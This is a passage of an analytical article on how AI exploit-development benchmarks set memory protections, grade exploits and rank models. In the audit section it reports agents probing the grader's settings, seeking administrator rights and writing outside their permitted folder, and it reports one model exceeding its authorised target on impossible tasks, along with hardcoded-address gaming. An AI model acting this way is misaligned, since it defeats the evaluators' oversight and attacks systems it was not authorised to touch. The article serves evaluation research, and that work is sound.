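They also stopped using fixed secrets, which could end up in a model's training data. The containers now generate each secret at run time from a configurable seed, so someone who knows the seed can reproduce the secret, and there is no permanent answer to publish. Lee and Brumley similarly make each grading round in ExploitBench deterministic given its seed, although the target's memory layout still varies.

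Even with ASLR off, a benchmark builder has to replay exploits to find out whether the rest of the system is stable. The replays will probably all give the same result for a simple single-threaded program, but probably not for a kernel race.

### Why a container image can't fix the layout

Distributing a benchmark as container images gives everyone the same program files, but not necessarily the same ASLR setting. On Linux, `randomize_va_space` controls ASLR for the whole system. According to Ubuntu, 0 turns ASLR off, 1 randomises the stack and libraries but not the heap, and 2 randomises the heap as well. Most systems use 2.

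Containers share the host's kernel, so they also share its ASLR setting. Linux allows some kernel settings to differ between containers, and Red Hat's *Namespaced and node-level sysctls* lists those known to do so, including most network settings and several for shared memory and message queues. The ASLR setting isn't on the list. An administrator has to change shared settings on the host itself.

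A process can also use the `personality` system call, which LLDB needed, to turn off ASLR for itself and the programs it starts. Docker allows only certain uses of this call by default. Cormack (2016), who added those exceptions in *Add some uses of personality syscall to default seccomp filter*, wrote that Docker generally wants to filter the call because "it allows disabling ASLR". A container run with Docker's default settings therefore uses the host's ASLR setting, even if the benchmark's instructions specify "ASLR off".

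Other software projects have run into the same limit. The change titled *ci* (2025) updates the instructions for a test suite that runs in Docker. Some of the tests fail when the kernel randomises addresses too widely, so the project now tells users to lower the randomness on their own machines, because it couldn't put that setting in the image.

In ExploitGym, the randomization setting is easier to reproduce for kernel tasks than for the others. Each kernel task runs in its own virtual machine, and Wang and colleagues turn KASLR off with a boot option, so anyone who starts the virtual machine with that option gets the same setting. For ordinary programs and V8, they control ASLR through the operating system, so anyone repeating the experiment has to configure it again. Their runs used three kinds of server, and ASLR had to be off on all of them for the results to be comparable.

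If one server had ASLR on by accident, the mistake would be easy to miss because the target would still start and answer requests normally. Exploits with hardcoded addresses would fail more often, making the agent appear weaker than it is. A server with ASLR off when the benchmark is supposed to have it on would make the agent appear stronger than it is.

Turning ASLR off for a whole host also weakens everything else on it, possibly including the software that contains and grades the agent, and may break the operator's security rules. *CNTR OS 000870*, a security check for clusters that run Red Hat's container platform, reports a problem if `randomize_va_space` isn't 2 on every host. A benchmark that needs fixed addresses can avoid both difficulties by running each target in its own virtual machine, because the setting then applies only inside that machine.

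Whichever method a builder chooses, the grader should check the result before it runs any exploits. It can start by reading `randomize_va_space`, but a process can turn ASLR off for itself without changing that setting. A more direct test is to start the target twice and compare the addresses of its code, libraries, stack and heap. These should all match if the layout is meant to be fixed. If ASLR is meant to be on, the stack, libraries and heap should differ, and so should the program's code if the build uses PIE.

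## Does an automatic grader need a fixed target?

A grader would need a fixed memory layout if it relied on predetermined addresses in the target's memory. None of the four main kinds of grader in current exploitation benchmarks relies on them. Three check whether the agent's input had an effect on the target, such as revealing a secret or causing a crash, and the fourth reads the record of the attempt.

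| Grader | Used in | What it checks | What can make the verdict vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag capture | ExploitGym, CyberBinGym | Whether the submitted secret matches the target's | Nothing, once the agent has submitted |
| Differential crash test | CyberBinGym, ExploitBench | Whether an input makes the vulnerable build fail but not the fixed one | Bugs that crash only under some layouts or timings |
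| Check built into the target | ExploitBench | Whether an exploit can complete a task that uses random values | Exploits that work only some of the time |
| AI judge | ExploitGym | Whether the exploit used the intended bug | The judge itself |

### Flag capture

In ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs, the target runs as a user with few rights, and the secret is readable only through a small helper program that runs with administrator rights no matter who starts it. Ordinary input to the target can't start the helper, but an exploit that has taken control of the target can. The grader then compares the secret the agent submits with the real one.

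Wang and colleagues use a similar helper for V8. They first removed the functions in V8's command-line shell that could run commands or read files without an exploit. For the kernel tasks, they put the secret on a disk device that a process can't open even if it has administrator powers inside a user namespace, so the agent has to gain those powers in the kernel itself.

In CyberBinGym, Wijayadi and colleagues similarly generate a new secret for each instance and place the helper at a random file path.

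The grader compares two strings and uses no memory addresses, so its result is the same whether the target's stack stayed in one place or moved repeatedly during the attempt. Both groups could therefore keep flag capture when they turned protections on.

The main weakness of flag capture is that a correct secret doesn't show how the agent got it. The agent might have used a program's normal ability to run commands, or attacked the container instead of the program. Wang and colleagues left out script interpreters with built-in access to files or the system shell, because one line of script would have been enough to get the secret. Wijayadi and colleagues read the record of each attempt that produced a correct flag, and reject the attempt if the agent reached the secret directly or used a command feature the program already had. A fixed memory layout would not remove the need for either precaution.

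### Crash tests on two builds

A differential crash test runs the same input on the vulnerable and fixed builds. If only the vulnerable build fails, the input has probably triggered the bug that the patch repaired.

CyberBinGym runs this test on separate sanitizer builds that the agent never sees. The vulnerable build must produce the expected sanitizer error, and the fixed build must not fail. A sanitizer tracks which memory the program is allowed to use, so it can report most overflows wherever the memory is.

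Without a sanitizer, the memory layout can determine whether a bug crashes the program. A read past the end of a buffer causes a crash only if it reaches an unmapped address. Under another layout, the same read may return meaningless data and the program may keep running. ExploitBench has one check that looks for a sanitizer report and two that compare how the vulnerable and fixed builds exit. The stricter of those two requires a memory-access crash on the vulnerable build and a normal exit on the fixed one.

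Benchmark builders can deal with most of this instability when they select tasks. Wijayadi and colleagues dropped candidates with unstable interfaces and candidates whose known triggering input didn't separate the two builds. They chose their 100 tasks from the remaining 604 pairs of programs.

Crash tests can give wrong results for reasons unrelated to ASLR. V8 compiles JavaScript while it runs, and a bug in that compiler may produce wrong code without causing an invalid memory access. Lee and Brumley found that such bugs rarely caused crashes, so both the sanitizer and the exit comparison missed them. They also had to prevent scripts in V8's shell from imitating a crash by choosing their own exit code.

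A crash test also doesn't show whether an agent has an exploit. In CyberBinGym, Kimi Code (the coding agent of the Chinese lab Moonshot) triggered the target bug in 64 tasks and captured no flags. Codex triggered it in 88 and captured 20 flags, but two of those came from tasks where it had failed the crash test. This can happen because Wijayadi and colleagues score crashes and flags separately and accept an exploit that uses a different bug.

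### Checks built into the target

ExploitBench is the best evidence that a grader can be deterministic while its target is random. Lee and Brumley added about 1,000 lines of code to V8's shell to give a submitted script extra functions during grading. These functions test the script on tasks whose answers the grader has just drawn at random.

To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the V8 heap sandbox, for example, the grader follows four steps:

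1. It reserves a page of memory outside the sandbox and writes a random 64-bit number there.
2. It calls a function in the agent's script and passes it the page's address.
3. The function returns a number.
4. The grader gives credit only if the two numbers match.

The page can be anywhere in memory, because the grader supplies its address while the exploit runs. Similar checks cover memory writes and the more limited reads and writes possible inside the sandbox.

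For address leaks, the agent's script submits an address, and the grader checks whether it falls within the program's code, the C library or the stack. The check runs inside the target, so it can look up those regions' locations in the current run. With ASLR off, passing this test would be very weak evidence of a leak, since the script could submit an address that the agent had seen in a debugger.

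Another check tests whether the exploit can control which instruction runs next. The grader reserves a page at a random address and makes it inaccessible. If the exploit sends the program there, the processor reports a fault, and the grader compares the fault's address with the page's.

The highest capability is running the attacker's own code. Lee and Brumley test for it by requiring the exploit to rename the program's main thread to a random string, which JavaScript in V8 can't ordinarily do. Their paper's implementation section instead describes an exploit that prints a name supplied by the grader, and it's unclear which version produced the published scores. In both versions, the name changes from round to round.

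The grader receives the results through a separate channel, so printing the expected answer doesn't help a script pass. Lee and Brumley also disabled the shell's file functions to stop scripts from reading the grader's secrets from the disk.

### Three rounds

Each time the agent asks for a grade, the grader runs the submission in three rounds. Before each round it draws a new test object, a new position inside the sandbox, a new address for the inaccessible page and a new thread name. A script can use each check only once per round, and it gets credit for a capability only if it succeeds in all three rounds.

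The full procedure runs the shell twelve times, because the grader covers the vulnerable and fixed builds in two configurations each. A simple submission takes tens of milliseconds, and one that crashes can take a few seconds.

The grader's random values come from a seed, and Lee and Brumley describe each round as "deterministic given its seed". Someone with the seed can recreate the tests. Each test has one correct answer, so no person or language model has to interpret the result.

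They go further and write that two gradings of the same submission give the same result. That should be true of an exploit that always works or never works. It isn't guaranteed for an exploit that guesses part of an address, because the seed controls only the values the grader draws, and Linux chooses the target's memory layout separately. So an unreliable exploit can pass once and fail the next time, even though the rule for giving credit is deterministic.

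### The 429 hardcoded addresses

After the experiments, Lee and Brumley used a program to check the records for cheating and errors. In 615 agent attempts, it found 429 submissions that contained a hardcoded address the agent had leaked earlier or guessed. None of these submissions earned credit, because the values they depended on changed between rounds.

The 615 attempts probably don't cover all nine models in the paper. With three attempts at each of 41 bugs, nine models would make 1,107 attempts, and 615 is the total for five. Lee and Brumley used a slightly different procedure to collect the data for the four Anthropic models, so the audit may have left those out.

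A fixed target could have let some of these submissions pass. If the memory layout and the grader's test values were the same in every round, an agent could leak an address once, paste it into its script and succeed in all three rounds. Anyone who repeated the test with the same set-up would get the same verdict, but it would not be a valid measure of whether the exploit can work out the memory layout of a running copy of V8, because the script would fail as soon as the addresses changed.

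It is hard to say how many of the 429 would have passed, because Lee and Brumley don't report how many submissions contained a real address. Their example, 0x12345678, looks like a placeholder and would probably fail on any target. Turning off ASLR alone would also have let only some of the submissions pass, since the grader would still have moved its own test values.

Changing the values also gives some protection against memorised answers, because an address copied from a write-up fails in a new round. The bugs in ExploitBench are public and some have published exploits, so a model may have seen one in training. A remembered technique can still work, though, and Lee and Brumley say agents did draw on known techniques.

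In the audit's most serious findings, agents looked for the grader's settings or tried to get administrator rights (19 cases), or tried to write outside their permitted folder (two cases). These attempts had little to do with memory addresses, and ordinary access controls blocked all of them. A benchmark with ASLR off would need the same controls.

### What this method costs

ExploitBench's checks work only for V8. The thread-name test, for instance, relies on V8 not renaming its main thread while running JavaScript. Another engine would need a test based on some other action that normal scripts can't perform. Flag capture is much easier to reuse, and Wang and colleagues applied it to programs from 161 projects as well as to V8. This is probably one reason that ExploitGym has 898 tasks and ExploitBench has 41.

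The thread-name test is also narrower than flag capture. It rejects an exploit that finishes in a different thread or ends by starting an existing helper program. GPT-5.4's V8 exploit in ExploitGym ended by starting the helper, so it would not have received credit for ExploitBench's highest capability. Lee and Brumley accept this limitation because they want to know how close an agent gets to a real browser attack. They say ExploitGym's helper is better for counting how many bugs lead to any kind of code execution.

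The three-round rule gives too little credit to exploits that work only some of the time. If runs are independent, an exploit that succeeds in 80% of them passes all three rounds only 51% of the time, and one that succeeds in 50% passes 12.5% of the time. Lee and Brumley say they intended this, because they think a V8 exploit should be reliable in the environment where they test it.

The rule is less strict than it looks, because an agent can request a grade as often as it likes within its 300 turns and keeps any capability it has earned even if later submissions fail. An exploit that works 50% of the time has about a 74% chance of passing at least once in ten requests. An agent that keeps resubmitting can therefore get credit for an exploit that a less persistent agent would probably abandon.

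The headline results are even more generous because they combine everything a model achieved in three attempts at each bug. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead charts the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model earned across its attempts. Succeeding in only one of three attempts lowers this average but not the combined result.

Results from three rounds are also weak evidence of how an exploit would perform elsewhere, because every round uses the same build of V8 in the same container. Lee and Brumley didn't test whether exploits work when the attacker is unsure of the version or when the heap is in a different state. They warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

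### The later "hardened" images

Generality Labs has since packaged the 41 tasks from Lee and Brumley's benchmark for Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The package uses newer container images, called v8-r2, which its documentation describes as "hardened" without listing what changed. V8's own protections were already on in the first version, so "hardened" probably refers to defences against cheating or to the container itself.

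Even the settings meant for comparison with the original benchmark don't exactly reproduce its environments or grading, according to the documentation. A difference between an old score and a new one could therefore come from the environments, the grader or the model.

The documentation is clearer about the software around the images. The containers have no network access. By default, a missing, malformed or incomplete grade counts as an error. The settings modelled on the original instead give a zero to an agent that stops without asking for a grade. Reporting an error is better when the grader fails, because a zero would suggest that the agent lacked ability.

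But a model that refuses the task and submits nothing also produces an error under the new default. If the average includes only attempts with a valid grade, frequent refusals could make a model look more capable than it would under the old rule. Two laboratories that treat these errors differently could get different scores from identical attempts, whatever the memory layout.

### The AI judge

ExploitGym's flag comparison is deterministic, but the AI review that follows it isn't. Wang and colleagues added the review because old versions of real software often contain several flaws, and some are easier to exploit than the one in the task.

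The review has a large effect on the results.

| Model | Flags captured | Counted as successes | Share counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The seven models captured 575 flags, of which 369 counted as successes after review. Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5, but had 31% more successes after the review. Most of the rejected exploits used a more powerful flaw that the agent had noticed near the intended one. Less often, the agent decided that the intended bug was unusable and searched for something else.

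Wang and colleagues tested two judges against human experts. Two of the researchers independently labelled 59 attempts and discussed their disagreements. They dropped one attempt because both were unsure about it, which left 30 exploits that used the intended bug and 28 that didn't. Codex with GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted exploits for unrelated bugs in the other two.

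In the main experiments, the two judges agreed on 294 (94%) of the 313 flags captured by the five models that Anthropic did not run. Claude Code was the only judge for the other 262 flags, which Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 captured.

Nearly half of the flags therefore had only the judge that made mistakes in the expert test, where it wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 unrelated exploits. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. Two errors are too few for a good estimate, so the true number could be close to zero or several times higher. These errors probably wouldn't change which model came first.

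These figures measure accuracy and agreement between judges, but not how often one judge would repeat its own verdict on the same attempt, which is a more direct test of reproducible grading. Agreement of 94% suggests that most cases are clear, but the verdicts on the rest could change if someone ran the review again.

Turning ASLR off does not make the judge's answer reproducible. The judge reads a record of what happened, and its answer can vary even if every address in that record stays the same. ExploitGym's main experiments used a fixed memory layout but a non-deterministic grader, while ExploitBench randomized the layout and gave credit by a deterministic rule.

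### Can a program check which bug an exploit used?

Running each exploit on the fixed build as well could replace the judge. An exploit that still works there can't depend on the bug the patch removed. A failure there is harder to interpret, because a patch can change the size of functions and shift the code that follows. An exploit for an unrelated bug may then fail just because its hardcoded addresses or distances are wrong. Turning ASLR off wouldn't help, because the two program files are different.

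ExploitBench avoids the AI judge partly because most of its checks test what a script can do to memory rather than which bug it exploits. Lee and Brumley write that the checks are aligned with the intended bug by design. But the paper describes the memory checks as running only on the vulnerable build, so an exploit for another bug in the same old version of V8 could apparently pass them. CyberBinGym also accepts other bugs, as did the Cyber Grand Challenge.

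Benchmark builders can test whether an agent can break into a program without identifying the bug it exploited, but they need to identify the bug if they want to know how dangerous a particular one is. Existing automatic checks don't fully establish which bug the agent exploited.

### Noisy verdicts in training

Lee and Brumley also care about deterministic grading because developers use benchmarks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. The attempts already differ by chance. If the grader also gives different rewards for the same submission, it is harder to tell which actions helped, and each training step is less accurate. Lee and Brumley argue that benchmarks with an AI judge have this problem even when the judge's settings minimise randomness.

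The argument is plausible, although they report no training experiment that measures the effect. It supports using a deterministic grader much more than using a fixed target. With more computing, random errors in the reward tend to average out over many attempts, but a consistent error remains. If a fixed layout let hardcoded addresses pass every time, the model would reliably learn to hardcode them during training.

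Some of the variation a random target causes is also useful. Under the three-round rule, an exploit that works 90% of the time earns credit more often than one that works 50% of the time, so the model has a reason to make its exploits more reliable. A fixed layout would remove that incentive for exploits that fail only when they guess an address wrong.

### Submitting a flag or submitting an exploit

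Whether a random memory layout affects grading depends on what the agent submits. In ExploitGym, the agent submits a secret after its attack on the live target has worked, so the layout can no longer affect the result when grading starts. Someone could compare the submitted secret with the correct one a year later and get the same result without running the target.

A passing verdict shows only that the agent succeeded at least once. In CyberBinGym's hardened rerun, one of Codex's two successful exploits connected repeatedly until it found addresses that worked. The agent also had to submit its exploit, but the automatic score depended on the flag.

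In ExploitBench, the agent submits a script and the grader runs it, so replays can measure the exploit's reliability. This gives more information than a flag, but it also makes the grade depend partly on chance. The argument for a fixed layout is therefore strongest for benchmarks that run a submitted exploit only once to grade it.

A benchmark can also require both, with the flag as evidence that the exploit worked once and the replays as evidence of how reliable it is. An exploit may contain its own retry loop, so the grader has to limit the time or the number of connections in each replay. Otherwise, a script that guesses once and a script that guesses five hundred times would both count as one try. The grader also has to create a new secret for every replay, because a script could otherwise print the flag that the agent captured earlier.

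## Does switching protections off make difficulty easier to set?

An automatic grader can handle a protected target, but the grades are of little use if nearly every model fails. Avoiding this is the best reason to switch protections off. Without ASLR and canaries, an agent's success depends more on understanding and exploiting the bug and less on a separate skill such as finding an address leak. Some bugs give an attacker too little control to get past the protections at all, so every model scores zero on those tasks. Removing the protections may make some of them solvable.

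### Floors and ceilings

The four weakest models in ExploitGym solved 15 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6), 12 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), seven (Claude Opus 4.7) and four (GLM-5.1) with protections off, and none with them on. This is a floor effect, in which tasks are so hard that models of different ability get the same score.

The zeros come from few attempts, because Wang and colleagues reran each model only on tasks it had already solved. GLM-5.1 had four attempts with protections on, and a model with a 30% chance on each would still fail all four about a quarter of the time. Opus 4.6's 15 failures are better evidence, since a model with an 18% chance per task would fail all 15 only about 5% of the time.

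The scores with protections off don't rank these models well either. The models scored 1.7%, 1.3%, 0.8% and 0.4% on 898 tasks, and luck could easily explain the three-task gap between the first two. The scores also partly reflect how willing a model was to keep going. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a bug wasn't exploitable, and GLM-5.1 refused 23 tasks on safety grounds.

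A task separates models best when their success rates on it are not close to 0 or 1. Suppose one model has twice the odds of another on every task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The gap between their scores then depends heavily on how hard the tasks are.

| Weaker model's chance per task | Stronger model's chance per task | Expected gap over 100 tasks |
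|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1 task |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8 tasks |
| 50% | 66.7% | 17 tasks |
| 90% | 94.7% | 5 tasks |
| 99% | 99.5% | Half a task |

In the simplest standard model of test scores, the information a task gives about ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01, so about 25 tasks with a 1% chance of success give as much information as one task with a 50% chance.

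Even without full protections, a strong agent can fail most tasks. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on 20 CyberBinGym tasks. Its success rate was 11.7% with one run per task, 20% with two and 25% with three, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. These rates imply that Codex solved two tasks twice, three tasks once and the other 15 never.

The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, where tasks are so easy that strong models all score close to the maximum. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were close to this ceiling, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Anthropic had the same problem when it released Mythos Preview, because no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure its abilities.

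Removing protections moves scores away from zero and towards the maximum, so it can help separate weak models while making strong ones look more alike. On ExploitGym's 185 V8 tasks, Mythos Preview solved 38 without protections and GPT-5.5 solved 27, a ratio of 1.4. In the reruns with protections on, they solved 17 and 3, a ratio of nearly 6. ExploitBench, which keeps V8's protections on, also showed a large gap. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 bugs in the main experiment, and GPT-5.5 on none.

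### Tasks that nobody has solved

With protections off, Wang and colleagues' agents solved 239 different tasks across all runs, including the six-hour ones. No agent solved the other 659 tasks, which make up 73% of the benchmark.

Some of these tasks may be impossible. ExploitGym doesn't have a reference exploit for every task, and many of its bugs came from fuzzing, which finds crashes whether or not an attacker could use them. If a bug can only make the program read from an invalid address and crash, turning off ASLR won't make it exploitable. Agents did better on V8 bugs reported by people than on those found by Google's fuzzing system, which suggests that some fuzzing bugs may be of little use to an attacker.

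Many of the unsolved tasks were possible, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks, and OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 42.4%. That is about 368 tasks, at least 129 of which no agent had solved in the original experiments.

Impossible tasks lower the highest achievable score by an unknown amount. They may also lead an agent to attack something it shouldn't. OpenAI tested what models do when a cybersecurity task is very hard or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

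A builder can avoid impossible tasks by choosing bugs that someone has already exploited. Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks use such bugs, taken from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries include working exploits. If an exploit worked with protections on, the task should be solvable with them on or off, so the builder doesn't need to remove them to make sure it can be solved. But a model may have seen a published exploit in training. Wang and colleagues count avoiding this risk as one advantage of not having a reference exploit for every task.

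### Putting tasks in order of difficulty

To set difficulty, a builder also needs to know which tasks are harder than others. Turning off ASLR and canaries doesn't provide that order.

CyberBinGym contains the most careful attempt to rate difficulty. Wijayadi and colleagues scored each task on the five signs of complexity described earlier, such as how hard the vulnerable code is to reach. Totals of 0–3 counted as low complexity, 4–5 as medium and 6–8 as high.

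| Complexity | Tasks | Codex triggered the bug | Codex captured the flag | Claude Code captured the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 19 (95%) | 3 (15%) | 0 |
| Medium | 40 | 35 (87.5%) | 6 (15%) | 2 (5%) |
| High | 40 | 34 (85%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10%) |

The levels roughly rank the tasks by how hard the bugs are to trigger, but not by how hard they are to exploit. Both agents captured flags most often on the high-complexity tasks. These numbers are too small to show that complex tasks are easier to exploit, but they don't support using the levels as a scale of exploitation difficulty. Wijayadi and colleagues warn that the levels don't guarantee such a ranking.

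They suggest that larger programs may give an attacker more to use after a crash. The scoring could also contribute, because CyberBinGym accepts exploits for bugs other than the intended one, so a task's rating may describe a bug the agent didn't use.

The type of bug was more closely related to difficulty. Codex exploited 8 of 15 tasks with invalid pointer access, but only 4 of 40 with spatial memory errors, the family that includes buffer overflows. Wijayadi and colleagues found this pattern after running the agents, however, and it might not hold for other programs.

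Experts can mislabel difficulty too. FrontierCyber, a private test set from the security company Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted bugs. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the seven "elite" challenges, so that label may reflect real difficulty, but both solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones.

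A single difficulty ranking may not fit every model. In ExploitGym's unprotected runs, Mythos Preview solved about 21% of both the ordinary-program and V8 tasks but only 6% of the kernel tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 14% of the ordinary-program tasks, 15% of the V8 tasks and 11% of the kernel tasks. Kernel tasks were much harder than the others for Mythos Preview, which solved 12 of them, but only slightly harder for GPT-5.5, which solved 22.

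A given bug should be at least as hard to exploit with protections on as with them off, because an exploit that gets past the protections will usually need little or no change to work without them. A benchmark builder can therefore make a task harder by turning protections on, without knowing how hard it was before. How much harder it becomes depends on the bug, as Sammartino and Pasquini's tests showed.

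### Partial credit on protected targets

A benchmark builder can also keep scores from clustering at zero by giving credit for partial exploits. In ExploitGym, an agent that can read and write any memory in the target but never runs its own code scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into five tiers, and ExploitBench's grader tests each one automatically. In the first tier, an agent reaches the code that the patch changed, and in the second it triggers the bug. In the third it gains some control over memory inside the V8 heap sandbox. In the fourth it leaks addresses or reaches memory outside the sandbox, and in the fifth it takes control of what the program executes. The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three attempts.

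| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Controlled execution | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
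| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show the two parts of the fifth tier. If the score counted only code execution, eight of the nine models would tie at zero, but the middle tiers separate most of them. Three models appear in both benchmarks. On ExploitGym's 185 unprotected V8 tasks, Opus 4.7 solved three, Gemini 3.1 Pro two and GLM-5.1 none. In ExploitBench, with protections on, they gained control inside the sandbox on 12, 16 and 3 of the 41 bugs, respectively. Partial credit on protected targets therefore separated these models better than a single pass or fail on unprotected ones, although ExploitBench also gave them the patch and three attempts at each bug.

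The lowest tier adds almost nothing, because agents have the patch and can see which code it changes. The second tier depends partly on the type of bug, since errors in V8's compiler rarely cause a crash. CyberBinGym's separate score for triggering the bug has a similar limit. It shows that Kimi Code had some ability despite producing no exploits, but it barely separates Codex (88 tasks) from Claude Code (85), even though Codex captured 20 flags and Claude Code six.

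Partial credit also depends on whether an agent submits unfinished work. Lee and Brumley ran a second experiment in which the software prompted models during the attempt, for example by asking for a submission after fifty turns without one. GPT-5.5's count in the third tier rose from 13 to 22, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8, which reversed their order. Gemini's count fell partly because connection failures ended attempts early. A gap of a few bugs in the middle tiers is weak evidence about which model is better at exploitation.

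### Comparing tasks with human results

Benchmark builders can also rank tasks by human results. Cybench uses first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the original competition took to solve a task. Its 40 tasks range from two minutes to almost 25 hours, so a builder can choose easier or harder tasks without running a model first. PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, uses the share of human practitioners who solved a task.

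These measures apply only if the agent faces the same target that people did. If a builder recompiles a Cybench program without its canary, the human solve time no longer measures the task's difficulty. If the canary was the main obstacle, a task that took people ten hours could take ten minutes without it.

Neither benchmark shows how much harder ASLR or canaries make a task for people. Most of Cybench's tasks involve cryptography, web applications or reverse engineering instead of memory corruption. PACEbench's defended tasks use web application firewalls, which filter requests before they reach a website. To measure this, researchers would have to give comparable groups of people the same bug, with the memory protections on for one group and off for the other.

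First-solve times are also noisy. Each comes from one team, which may have worked on other tasks first, and the fastest time among several hundred teams is a poor guide to how long a typical expert would need.

### How the balance shifts as models improve

Between May and September 2026, the leading models stopped scoring at the bottom of the scale on protected V8 targets. In Lee and Brumley's main experiment, none of the eight publicly available models used any of the bugs to run its own code. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

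| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% |

All these figures come from OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Opus 5 on both benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out in November, so the best ExploitGym score from September may no longer be the highest.

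The ExploitBench scores are for targets with protections on, but OpenAI doesn't say whether protections were on in its ExploitGym runs. They were probably off, as in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, but a reader can't safely assume this when comparing the ExploitGym scores with others.

If that is right, the benchmark with protections on reached its ceiling first, partly because of how the two benchmarks are scored. OpenAI combined the results of five attempts at each bug and gave full credit if any of them ran the attacker's code. ExploitGym gives no partial credit and counts only exploits for the intended bug.

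OpenAI thinks its ExploitBench results may be inflated because Astra had seen historical vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, recalled a different published V8 bug and used that one to run its code. Astra scored 100% on the original 41 bugs even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so they can no longer be used to measure whether more effort helps it.

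To bring scores below 100%, OpenAI built a set of 20 newer, serious V8 vulnerabilities, disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The new set tests for code execution in V8 and in official Chrome releases, so the drop from 100% isn't due only to the age of the bugs. OpenAI notes that some of the bugs may not allow code execution under the test's rules.

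Models can still score higher on ExploitGym, but it is hard to say by how much. Mythos Preview solved 23% of the original tasks with six hours for each, and Astra solved 42.4% of a slightly smaller set with no time limit. A score near the middle of the range is good for comparing models if most of the unsolved tasks are possible. But if only half of all the tasks are exploitable, the highest possible score is 50%, and Astra has already reached 85% of that.

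The change from one model to the next doesn't settle this. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that a version of GPT-5.5 for security work had already scored 39.5% in June. Astra's gain of about three points could mean that few solvable tasks remain, that the remaining ones are much harder, or that the two runs had different conditions.

Unprotected tasks are still useful for weaker models, which may score zero on anything harder. For the strongest models, benchmark builders now have more reason to turn protections on, and ExploitGym already includes a protected version of every task. Builders can also change the difficulty without changing the target, by adjusting the limit on an agent's effort. OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% on the newer V8 bugs to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and reports that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings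 when it ran into fewer limits.

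## How much realism is lost when protections are off?

Two of the benchmarks tested agents on the same tasks with protections off and on. In ExploitGym, agents repeated 69 of their 369 successes after Wang and colleagues turned the protections on. In CyberBinGym, Codex repeated two of its 20. These are large drops, but the protections may not fully explain them. An agent that solves a task once often fails on a second try, even if the target hasn't changed.

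### ExploitGym with protections on

Wang and colleagues reran each model with protections on, using the tasks it had solved without them. Each cell of the table gives the number of tasks solved without protections, then the number of those solved again with protections on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All tasks | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
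| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 5.6% |
| The other four models | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

No single factor converts an unprotected score into a protected one. Applying Mythos Preview's 29% to GPT-5.4's 54 successes would predict 15 or 16 protected successes, about five times the real number. Applying GPT-5.4's 5.6% to Mythos Preview would predict about nine, when the real number is 45.

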